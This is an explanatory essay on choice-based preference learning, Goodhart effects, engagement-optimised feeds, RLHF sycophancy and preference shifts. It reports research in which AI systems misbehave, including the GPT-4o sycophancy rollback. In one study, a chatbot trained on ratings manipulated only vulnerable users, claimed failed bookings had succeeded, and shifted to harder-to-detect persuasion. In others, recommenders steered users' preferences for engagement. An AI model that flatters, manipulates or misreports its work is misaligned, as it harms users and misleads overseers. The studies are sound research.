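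Most methods also assume that the person's way of choosing is fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even earlier work that allows for uncertainty and mistakes makes this assumption. Someone who has just taken up baking may click on a dozen poor lessons before she learns to recognise a good one, so her early clicks poorly predict what she will value later.

### Should economists keep to choices?

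In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend a strict version of Samuelson's approach. They argue that economics aims to explain and predict choices, so a utility function is only a convenient description of those choices. In their view, evidence about brains or happiness can't support or refute an economic model that makes no claims about either. They think judging whether people's choices are good for them is more like a therapist's job than an economist's.

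Economists can also use this approach to detect inner conflict without asking people how they feel. In earlier work on temptation, Gul and Pesendorfer studied choices between sets of options. If Nina pays for an app that blocks her feed after ten o'clock, she reveals that she prefers an evening without the feed to one in which she could use it. But the feed's records contain only what she picked once she was there. And if she sometimes removes the blocker at eleven, her choices alone don't show whether buying it or removing it was the mistake.

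Since the 1970s, Amartya Sen has criticised treating choice and preference as the same thing. In one of his examples, a polite guest would like an apple but declines the last one in the bowl. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one. His choice between an apple and nothing depends on how many apples are in the bowl, which breaks the usual rules of consistency even though he is behaving sensibly.

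An economist can reply that taking the last apple and taking one of two are different options. This makes the guest's choices consistent, but the same reply could make anyone's choices consistent. Tom could say that cake on Monday and cake on Tuesday are different goods. If economists may always redescribe the options, no choice can count as inconsistent. To decide which descriptions are reasonable, they need to know something about what people care about, and they can't learn all of this from the choices themselves.

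The philosopher Daniel Hausman makes a related objection in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012). Choices result from preferences together with beliefs, so they don't reveal preferences unless the beliefs are known. Romeo kills himself because he wrongly believes that Juliet is dead, so his choice doesn't show that he preferred death to a life with her, even though that life was available. Hausman thinks economists should keep the concept of preference, but treat it as a judgement that helps to explain choices. His view seems right for any system that is meant to serve people, while Gul and Pesendorfer's approach is often enough for one that only has to predict what people do.

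Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a compromise in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They keep choices as the main evidence but also record the conditions in which people made them, such as the time of day, the wording or the default. One option counts as better than another only if people never choose the other when both are available, under any conditions. If Nina picks the bread lesson over an advertisement at every hour, the lesson counts as better for her. If she picks the lesson over the quarrel when she plans her evening at noon, but picks the quarrel at eleven at night, the method ranks neither above the other.

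To fill such gaps, Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to discard choices when other evidence shows that people misunderstood their options. One of their examples is an American in London who looks left, sees nothing coming and steps in front of a car approaching from the right. His choice to step out doesn't show that he wanted to be hit. Nina's case is harder because she understands what both videos are when she chooses between them at eleven at night.

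## What happens when systems maximise observed choices

Showing Nina the video she is most likely to click serves her well if her clicks reflect what she values. But choosing videos this way also tends to select the ones for which her clicks are misleading.

### Why the top score is usually too high

Suppose each video's score is its true value to a viewer plus an error. Values and errors are independent, and both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. How much is a video with a score of 4 worth? Value and error contribute to the score in the same way, so on average each makes up half of it, and the video is worth 2. More generally, for bell curves,

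average true value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

Errors cancel out across all the videos, but not across the high-scoring ones, because overestimated videos are more likely to score high. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems in designing AI systems, calls this regressional Goodhart. It is a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

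In this example, the feed has still picked the best video it could. Halving every score would make the estimates right on average and leave the same video at the top. Correcting the scores can change the order only if some are less reliable than others. Suppose a new video scores 5 with an error variance of 4, while a familiar one scores 3 with an error variance of 1. The formula gives an average value of 1 for the new video and 1.5 for the familiar one, so the feed should show the familiar one.

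A calibrated click model has in effect already made this correction, but only for clicks, not for what Nina values.

Rare but large errors do more damage when there are many options. Suppose 99% of scores are exactly right, and the other 1% have errors with a standard deviation of 10. Across all videos, the variance of the errors is still 1. The table shows how much the top-scoring video is worth on average.

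| Videos to choose from | Ordinary errors | Rare, large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

Among ten videos, probably none has a large error in its score, but among a million, about 10,000 do. The video with the highest score in the million will almost certainly be one of those 10,000. Its score will typically be about 39, nearly all of it error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more extreme result about errors with heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve. If the tail is heavy enough compared with that of the true values, then as the required score rises, the average value of the options that pass ends up no higher than that of options picked at random. If very large errors are rare enough, that average can keep rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's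 law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish cases in which further optimisation is useless from those in which it does harm, as in the right-hand column of the table.

The proofs by Kwa and colleagues about selecting high scores assume that errors are independent of value. That assumption is doubtful for a feed, because a misleading title can increase a video's clicks while making it less worth watching. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption and find that when both values and errors have light tails, dependence between them does not change the kind of effect that selection has.

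### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Errors can also be systematic. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. Her host may conclude that she wants more, while she is hoping he will take the bowl away.

In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share one account. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. After each video, the impulsive self goes straight on to the next with probability p, whatever the reflective self wants. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It remains interested after each video with probability q, and while interested it gets an average value of v per video. Each video also takes up time that is worth 1 to it. On average,

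videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the videos the reflective self wants to watch, and the second covers those the impulsive self watches after that, which take time and give the reflective self no benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness.

Suppose v is 1.6 for Nina. The table shows what happens when the feed changes p or q.

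| Feed | p | q | Videos watched | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0 | 0.83 | 6 | 3.6 |
| More moreish | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Still more moreish | 0.75 | 0.80 | 8 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both increase Nina's viewing from five videos to six, but one leaves her better off and the other worse off. A company that sees only how much she watches can't tell which has happened. If it keeps increasing the feed's moreishness, her engagement rises until she suddenly deletes the app, because her reflective self now expects each visit to leave her worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the most engaging feed leaves the user no better off than if she had never opened it.

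Engagement can also be a misleading measure of welfare when the viewer has no impulsive self. If a baker stretches a short course over twice as many videos, Nina might watch ten with a value of 1.2 each. Her welfare would be 0.2 × 10 = 2, less than the 3 she got from five better videos.

But moreishness isn't always bad. If the changes that raised p to 0.5 had also raised the value of each video to 2, her welfare would have been 5 − 1 = 4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is close to best for users when nothing on the service is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable. A library of baking lessons might nearly meet these conditions, but a feed that mixes lessons with celebrity quarrels probably doesn't.

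The company would need other data to tell these cases apart. It could ask people how long they had meant to stay and compare that with how long they did. It could also count how many people open the app, since longer visits by fewer people suggest moreishness. Changes to the design can help too. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. If many people leave when the app suggests a break, they may have been watching only on impulse.

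The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. This is plausible for someone who regrets most of her evenings on the app, but less so for someone who plans to read Proust every night and happily watches quarrels instead.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then answered questions about all these tweets in random order.

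The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the latest ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Wanting such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
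| Wanting such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, users liked the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking slightly more than the latest tweets, and the ranked tweets made them a little happier as well as angrier. But the latest tweets are a weak comparison, because they are chosen by time, regardless of quality. Even so, users preferred the latest political tweets to the ones the ranking chose. Earlier tests inside the company had found that the ranking increased the time people spent on Twitter, a measure of engagement.

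The researchers also simulated a feed based on stated preferences by taking the ten tweets each person most wanted from the 20 or so collected. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Giving people what they say they want could therefore shield them from criticism without reducing the attacks they see on their opponents.

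In the simulation, choosing the less hostile of equally wanted tweets made the feed much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. The simulation had few tweets to choose from, and about half of them had been selected for engagement. A company with millions of tweets might find more that people from both sides want to read.

Some kinds of engagement seem to be better guides to what people value than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts they followed matched their own values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that X's ranking amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with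 their own. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, but replies didn't, perhaps because people often reply to argue. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If someone replies to posts that annoy her, the system may therefore show her more of them. The study doesn't prove that this happens, and its data on personal engagement came from only 149 people.

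### Changing the ranking

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks. This made it possible to measure effects over time, which an audit of one moment can't do. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, possibly because people kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed.

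Neither change had a significant effect on life satisfaction or on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other. So the ranking increased engagement without measurably improving life satisfaction. However, a question about life as a whole may be too broad to detect the effect of a feed.

The largest test of alternative rankings ran for six months around the 2024 American presidential election. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. A control group kept the normal rankings. The other participants got one of five alternatives, which, for example, promoted constructive posts, added news from reliable sources, or showed posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans.

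On average, the alternatives reduced a measure of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The effect is small, and the study tested ten main outcomes, so chance could have produced one result of this strength. But the estimated effects of all five alternatives were in the same direction, and an earlier ten-day experiment on X by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues found a reduction of 2.1 points. The study found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

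Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. So X, at least, could have had slightly more engagement and slightly less polarisation. However, people reported slightly worse experiences on average, mainly with the alternative that added news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. A ranking can therefore improve one measure of what is good for people while worsening another.

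Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because people would then start to write different posts. Their extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Both points are reasonable, but several large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election, run in cooperation with Meta, found no effect on polarisation from a chronological feed, fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from like-minded sources. Controlled experiments with artificial rankings, such as those in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), tend to give clearer results, but they can't show how large the effects are on a real service.

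### Training chatbots on people's ratings

Chatbots can also learn to maximise people's choices. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each reply a score r that fits these choices. It uses the random utility formula, so the odds that raters pick reply A over reply B are e^(r(A) − r(B)). The developers then train the chatbot to write replies with high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with:

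goal = average score − β × divergence from the original model

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If training finds the best solution, it multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by e^((r(A) − r(B))/β).

Strong optimisation can make a chatbot almost always do something that raters only slightly prefer. Suppose raters prefer a flattering reply to an honest one 60% of the time, and the original model writes each equally often. The flattering reply then scores higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If β is 1, the trained chatbot flatters 60% of the time, as often as raters prefer it. If β is 0.1, which makes the optimisation stronger, the odds of flattery are 1.5¹⁰ to 1, and the chatbot flatters 98% of the time.

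There is good evidence that raters reward agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, and both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one.

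Raters may fail to notice that a reply is wrong, but people also seem to like agreement for its own sake. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people talk to chatbots about personal conflicts. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its replies higher and were more willing to use it again. A system that chose between the chatbots by ratings or return visits would therefore have picked the one that gave worse advice.

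### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

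The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably made the problem worse. It described this as an early assessment and did not report how much sycophancy each change had caused.

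OpenAI's tests of the new version had mostly come out well. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust the users' response over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on thumbs-up ratings will flatter more and then do well in a test that counts those ratings. A measure not used in training would have been a better check. The testers' impressions were closer to such a measure, though they were vague and came from only a few people.

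OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B tests look good. These are sensible changes, but a company can only test for faults it has thought of. Research suggests that ratings could also encourage faults that affect few users, and an average over all users could easily miss these. In simulations by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024), chatbots trained on user feedback learned to manipulate the minority of users who responded well to it, while behaving normally with everyone else.

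### Surveys, delayed judgements and controls

The most direct remedy is to train a model on survey answers, as Meta did for Reels, and use its predictions to help rank content. Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts familiar with seven large platforms agreed that using such predictions can improve user retention. But engagement still has much more influence on rankings, partly because there is far more data on it.

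Combining surveys with engagement data helps most when their errors have different causes. Suppose a video's engagement score and its survey score each equal its true value plus an independent error, with all variances equal to 1. Averaging the two scores halves the variance of the error, so a video with an average score of 4 has an expected true value of 4 × 1/1.5, or about 2.7, compared with 2 for a video that scores 4 on one measure alone. The gain disappears if both scores contain the same error. This could happen if Nina, at eleven at night, both clicks on the quarrel and truthfully says that she wants more like it.

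Asking Nina the next morning might avoid this. In its first statement about GPT-4o, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. But a delayed judgement usually covers a whole session. If Nina regrets an hour in which she watched 60 videos, her answer doesn't identify which videos caused the regret, and the system would need many such answers to identify them.

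Return visits are easier to collect than answers. Arpit Agarwal and colleagues propose using them in *System-2 recommenders* (2024), reasoning that people come back to a service because it has been useful to them. This fits the two-selves model, in which the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But people also open apps out of habit, and participants in Cheng's study were more willing to return to the chatbot that flattered them.

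Controls such as a "show less" button let people correct the system themselves, but Milli and colleagues note that users often still struggle to get the recommendations they say they want. A button also requires Nina to stop and reflect when she is least likely to. Break reminders and limits that she sets in advance depend less on her self-control at eleven at night.

### Limits on optimisation

A system can also stop short of maximising its score. In the earlier example with a million videos, suppose the feed shows a random video from the top-scoring tenth instead of the one with the highest score. With rare but large errors, the average value rises from 0.4 to 1.7, because most videos in the top tenth have correct scores. With ordinary errors, it falls from 3.4 to 1.2. Whether this limit helps therefore depends on the kind of errors in the scores, which the company may not know.

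For chatbots, the penalty for straying from the original model limits this maximisation. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail if the errors in the reward have heavy tails. The chatbot could then write a reply with an extremely high score one time in a thousand and behave normally otherwise. Its average score would rise greatly and the penalty would stay small, but its usual replies would be no better. The two reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed scores, so this particular failure may be unlikely with similar models. Capping the reward would also prevent it.

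A limit is less effective against a systematic preference like the one for flattery. In the example with the two replies, raising β from 0.1 to 1 cut the flattery from 98% to 60%, but the chatbot still flattered more than it had before training. A stronger penalty would also reduce any real improvements that raters had rewarded.

### Is engagement good enough?

Defenders of engagement can point out that survey answers are also flawed. People may say in a survey that they want documentaries because it sounds better, and then never watch one. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that economists usually trust choices more, since stated preferences may not predict what people do. Every alternative also requires someone to decide what is good for users. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, researchers and a panel of judges decided which kinds of posts to promote, and users reported slightly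 worse experiences. An adult who wants to watch celebrities argue may reasonably object to a company deciding that baking lessons would be better for her.

This is a strong argument against companies imposing their own idea of how people should spend their evenings. It is a weaker argument for maximising engagement, because engagement isn't a neutral record of what people choose. Somebody at X decided how much more a reply should count than a like, so people who reply to posts they hate are shown more posts like them without having chosen to be.

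Besides clicking, people choose whom to follow, and some pay for apps that block their feeds. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song found that people used social media less when they could limit their own future use, and estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use. The exact figure depends on their model, but a system that learns from people's choices should count their decisions to set limits as well as the clicks they make when no limit is in place.

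Respecting people's considered choices wouldn't always produce the outcome critics of engagement want. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company soon gave paying customers the old model back. It was no longer the version from April, but some users had grown attached to its warmth. They asked for it openly, so the company couldn't dismiss their preference as a passing impulse, but it also couldn't assume that the model was good for them.

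Engagement is probably an adequate guide to what people want when the options are similar and easy to judge, such as two bread lessons. It is much less reliable for political posts, personal advice or anything that people often wish they had stopped watching sooner. For these, a company could let Nina decide at noon how her feed should work at eleven at night. She might choose badly, but she would be making the decision herself, instead of the company making it or inferring it from her late-night clicks.

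## When a system changes the preferences it learns from

Nina can decide at noon how her feed should work at eleven at night, but by then the feed may already have influenced what she wants. A preference shift is a change that a system causes in what its user wants.

Nina's choices can also change for other reasons:

- She might learn a fact. She stops watching one baker after hearing that his recipes don't work. She still wants good bread, and would go back to him if the report turned out to be false.
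- She might discover a taste she already had. The feed shows her a pottery video for the first time and she enjoys it at once, as she would have a year earlier.
- She might do something she still dislikes. She keeps paying for an app because it hides the "cancel" button, and she cancels as soon as she finds it.

Nina's preferences have shifted, in the sense used here, if the system has caused her to choose differently even when she has the same information and options as before and nobody is pressing her. Because people's tastes also change for other reasons, identifying the system's effect means comparing what she wants now with what she would have wanted under a different feed. A preference shift is therefore an intervention effect, and her click record doesn't show what she would have wanted under that other feed.

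### Learning to like jazz

Suppose Omar's music app plays him jazz every morning. In January it sounds like noise to him, but by April he chooses it himself. He has learned to follow the tune through the improvisation, which is closer to a skill than a fact. He didn't just discover a taste he already had, because he disliked the same records in January.

Whether his preferences have changed depends on how we describe them. His ranking of records has changed, but he may have wanted music he could get absorbed in all along, in which case he still wants the same thing and now gets it from jazz.

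In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) recommend always assuming that tastes are stable over time and similar between people, and explaining changes in behaviour by changes in costs and incomes. In their account of music, for example, people want "music appreciation", which they produce from listening time and skill. The skill, a form of what they call consumption capital, grows with listening.

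Suppose an hour of jazz gives Omar one unit of enjoyment in January and three in April, while an hour of television always gives him two. He therefore needs 60 minutes of jazz for one unit of enjoyment in January but only 20 in April, compared with 30 minutes of television. He switches to jazz because it now gives him the same enjoyment in less time, although he values enjoyment exactly as he did before.

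Stigler and Becker call this a beneficial addiction. In a harmful addiction, such as heroin, past use reduces the benefit of later use, so the user needs more of the drug to feel the same euphoria. If users' demand for euphoria hardly responds to its rising cost, they take more and more heroin even as they get less euphoria from it.

Becker and Kevin Murphy developed the idea further in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), where people foresee how consuming something now will affect them later. The theory predicts that smokers will cut down as soon as they hear of a future tax rise. In 2001 Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi found that they do, but showed that smokers who think ahead and lack self-control would do the same. Other evidence for the theory is less reliable, as Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst showed when they applied a standard test to national sales figures and found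 signs of rational addiction to milk.

Stigler and Becker accept that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. It explains Omar's case well. But an economist can keep anyone's tastes fixed in the model by adding another kind of capital, just as redescribing the options can make any set of choices consistent.

The theory also doesn't remove the problem with feeds. Whether a feed changes Nina's tastes or her consumption capital, it changes what she will click later, and a company can profit from that. Stigler and Becker conclude that a heroin user is better off than if someone had stopped them, but only if the user accurately foresaw the consequences. Nina can hardly foresee what several years of personalised videos will do to her.

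### A feed that makes someone angrier

Suppose Nina's feed starts showing her posts that attack the political party she opposes. A few months later, she is angry most evenings and clicks on nearly all of these posts.

Her anger may be a mood that passes by morning. She may also have come to believe false things about her opponents, in which case the truth might change her behaviour. If she would still look for these posts when calm and well informed, her preferences have shifted. All of these could happen together, and her clicks would look much the same in each case. Omar has also become easier to predict, so her increased predictability doesn't settle the matter either.

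There is good evidence that a feed can change people's feelings. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*). They used a language model to find posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and showed some people more of them and others fewer. People who saw more felt more negative about the other party, and people who saw fewer felt more positive. Seeing the posts also made people sadder and angrier straight away.

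This doesn't show that people came to want such posts. It's also weak evidence that platforms profit from anger, since Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on how often people reposted or liked posts.

### Why steering people can pay

In the first example of Nina's feed, she had a 30% chance of clicking a bread lesson and a 10% chance of clicking a celebrity quarrel. Suppose the feed has 100 places in each of two months, and that a month of quarrels would make her like them enough to click 60% of them the next month.

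| Plan | Clicks in month 1 | Clicks in month 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread lessons in both months | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Quarrels in both months | 10 | 60 | 70 |

A system that maximises clicks over one month will show her bread lessons, but one that maximises total clicks will show her quarrels, even though they get fewer clicks in the first month. With her original tastes, she would have clicked on only 20 of the 200 quarrels.

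A smaller change in taste takes longer to produce a gain in clicks. If Nina's click rate for quarrels rose only to 40%, the two plans would tie after three months, at 90 clicks each. Over four months, the quarrels would get 130 clicks, compared with 120 under the other plan.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Companies can train recommenders by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training makes those that led to a higher total reward more likely. If a month of quarrels tends to come before a month with many clicks, training will favour quarrels. Clicks add the same amount to the total whether the system got them by learning Nina's tastes or by changing them. This is a case of performative prediction in which the person's tastes respond to the system.

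Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give reasons why some tastes bring in more engagement than others. The service may have more videos for one taste than for another, and people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones.

Predictable people can also be more profitable. Suppose Nina wants baking videos on half of her evenings and gossip on the other half, and the feed can't predict which. Whatever it puts at the top will suit her only half the time. If she came to want gossip every evening, the feed could suit her every time, even if she enjoyed each video no more than before.

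### Steering simulated viewers

Carroll and colleagues tested whether a company could detect preference shifts before releasing a new recommender. They used simulated viewers because nobody can directly observe a real viewer's preferences.

Each viewer's preferences and each video were directions on a circle, and a video was more engaging the closer its direction was to the viewer's. Viewers gradually adjusted their preferences towards what they expected the feed to offer, because it is convenient to want what is available. In some parts of the circle they also chose less randomly, which made them more profitable to a recommender.

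The table shows the average total value of the videos that viewers chose. "Natural" preferences are the preferences viewers would have developed with a feed of random videos.

| Recommender | Judged by current preferences | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
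| Long-term, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the one that looked a single step ahead, by moving viewers' preferences into one small region of the circle. Its videos had slightly negative value when judged by viewers' initial preferences. The one-step recommender shifted preferences the same way, but less strongly. Penalising these shifts largely prevented them, but engagement was 30% lower than the long-term recommender's.

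A company would have to estimate these effects from past records, so the researchers trained a model on the lists of videos that other recommenders had offered and the choices viewers had made. The model underestimated the harm. It estimated the value of the long-term recommender's videos, measured by viewers' initial preferences, at 1.28, when the true figure was −0.08. But it correctly ranked the penalised version above the unpenalised one.

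The results show that ordinary training can lead a system to steer people if doing so increases its reward. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulation in which steering would increase reward, so the results don't establish that it would on real services. Their method also needs a model of how preferences lead to choices, which is hard to get right for real people. A penalty of this kind might also have kept Omar from learning to like jazz.

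### Which preferences should count?

Anyone designing such a penalty must decide which of a person's preferences to protect. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight ways of deciding this, using small invented examples.

In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy videos, but watching a single one would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more. He would rate the first video at −100 and each later one at +100. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one.

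| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | If leaving Bob alone scores zero, converting him pays off by the third video. |
| Those at the end | Converting Bob pays off at once, because his original objection no longer counts. |
| Those at the start | The system pushes Derek into poetry and keeps him there although he now hates it. |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system still pushes Derek into poetry, and gets no credit for helping anyone develop better preferences. |
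| Those at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often the system can do little or nothing. |
| Those at the next moment only | The system shows clickbait, which attracts people now and disappoints them later. |
| One set chosen as the right one, such as what the person would want without biases | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person, as with Derek. |
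| All those the person might come to have, each with a veto | Often the system can do nothing. |

A system that counts only people's initial preferences can also prevent them from changing their minds. If a therapy chatbot learned what Charlie wanted while he still believed in his unhealthy habits of thought, it might keep encouraging them when he would otherwise have begun to question them. A system that looks only one step ahead, on the other hand, does not account for long-term harm. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored training its recommender to optimise over longer periods partly to avoid clickbait.

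Each example shows only that a rule can fail, not that it often does. A rule that is wrong for Derek might work well for nearly everyone else. More importantly, the examples show that the same ratings can describe good and bad influence. Omar could have rated his first jazz record at −100 and every later one at +100, like Bob. A formula that uses only these ratings can't allow the jazz and forbid the conspiracy videos, so somebody has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

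One option is to ask people beforehand. Omar could tell his app that he would like to learn to enjoy jazz, and Bob could rule out conspiracy videos. This would handle both cases well, but it relies on the preferences people start with, so it wouldn't help Charlie.

### Chatbots that learned whom to manipulate

A chatbot can write whatever earns approval, whereas a feed can only choose among existing videos. Williams, Carroll and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models simulated the users, who wanted therapy, help with a booking, advice about a risky decision, or a conversation about politics.

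Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When its booking tool failed, it often told users that the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and gave higher ratings when it reported success.

In another test, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, it scored the same as before training.

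The safeguards worked only partly. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped more. But in the booking task, the chatbot then switched from lying to talking users out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues designed some of them to rate harmful replies highly. The study therefore shows what training can do with such ratings but does not estimate how many people would give them. The conversations were only one or two turns long. When the researchers trained over as many as ten steps, the training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

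Most of what the chatbot learned didn't work by changing preferences either. The therapy users already wanted encouragement, and the booking users believed something false. The advice task came closest, because users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, became more likely to do it after the chatbot left out the risks. But the missing facts may explain this, rather than a change in what they wanted. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that real users' ratings can also encourage bad behaviour, though of a milder kind.

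### Evidence from real people

Most research on real people has studied whether recommendations make their political views more extreme. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, some were offered three more from the same side and one from the other, while the rest were offered two from each side.

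The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. In the fourth experiment, some people saw increasingly extreme videos, which also had little effect. These results are good evidence against the idea that a few slanted recommendations radicalise large numbers of people. But each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out long-term effects or effects on small, vulnerable groups.

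Longer experiments have found some small effects. In the seven-week study of X by Gauthier and colleagues, users who switched to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They also became 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky positively. Their party allegiance didn't change. The ranked feed showed fewer posts from traditional media, so these users may have changed their views because they saw different news. Of these results, the change in priorities is closest to a preference shift.

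Switching the ranked feed off had no comparable effect, so the feed's influence may last after people stop using it. That could also explain why the earlier experiments with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram found no effect.

The alternative rankings tested by Stray and colleagues narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two American parties by about 1.5 points. That gap has grown by an average of 0.6 points a year over the past few decades, so the change equalled about two and a half years of growth.

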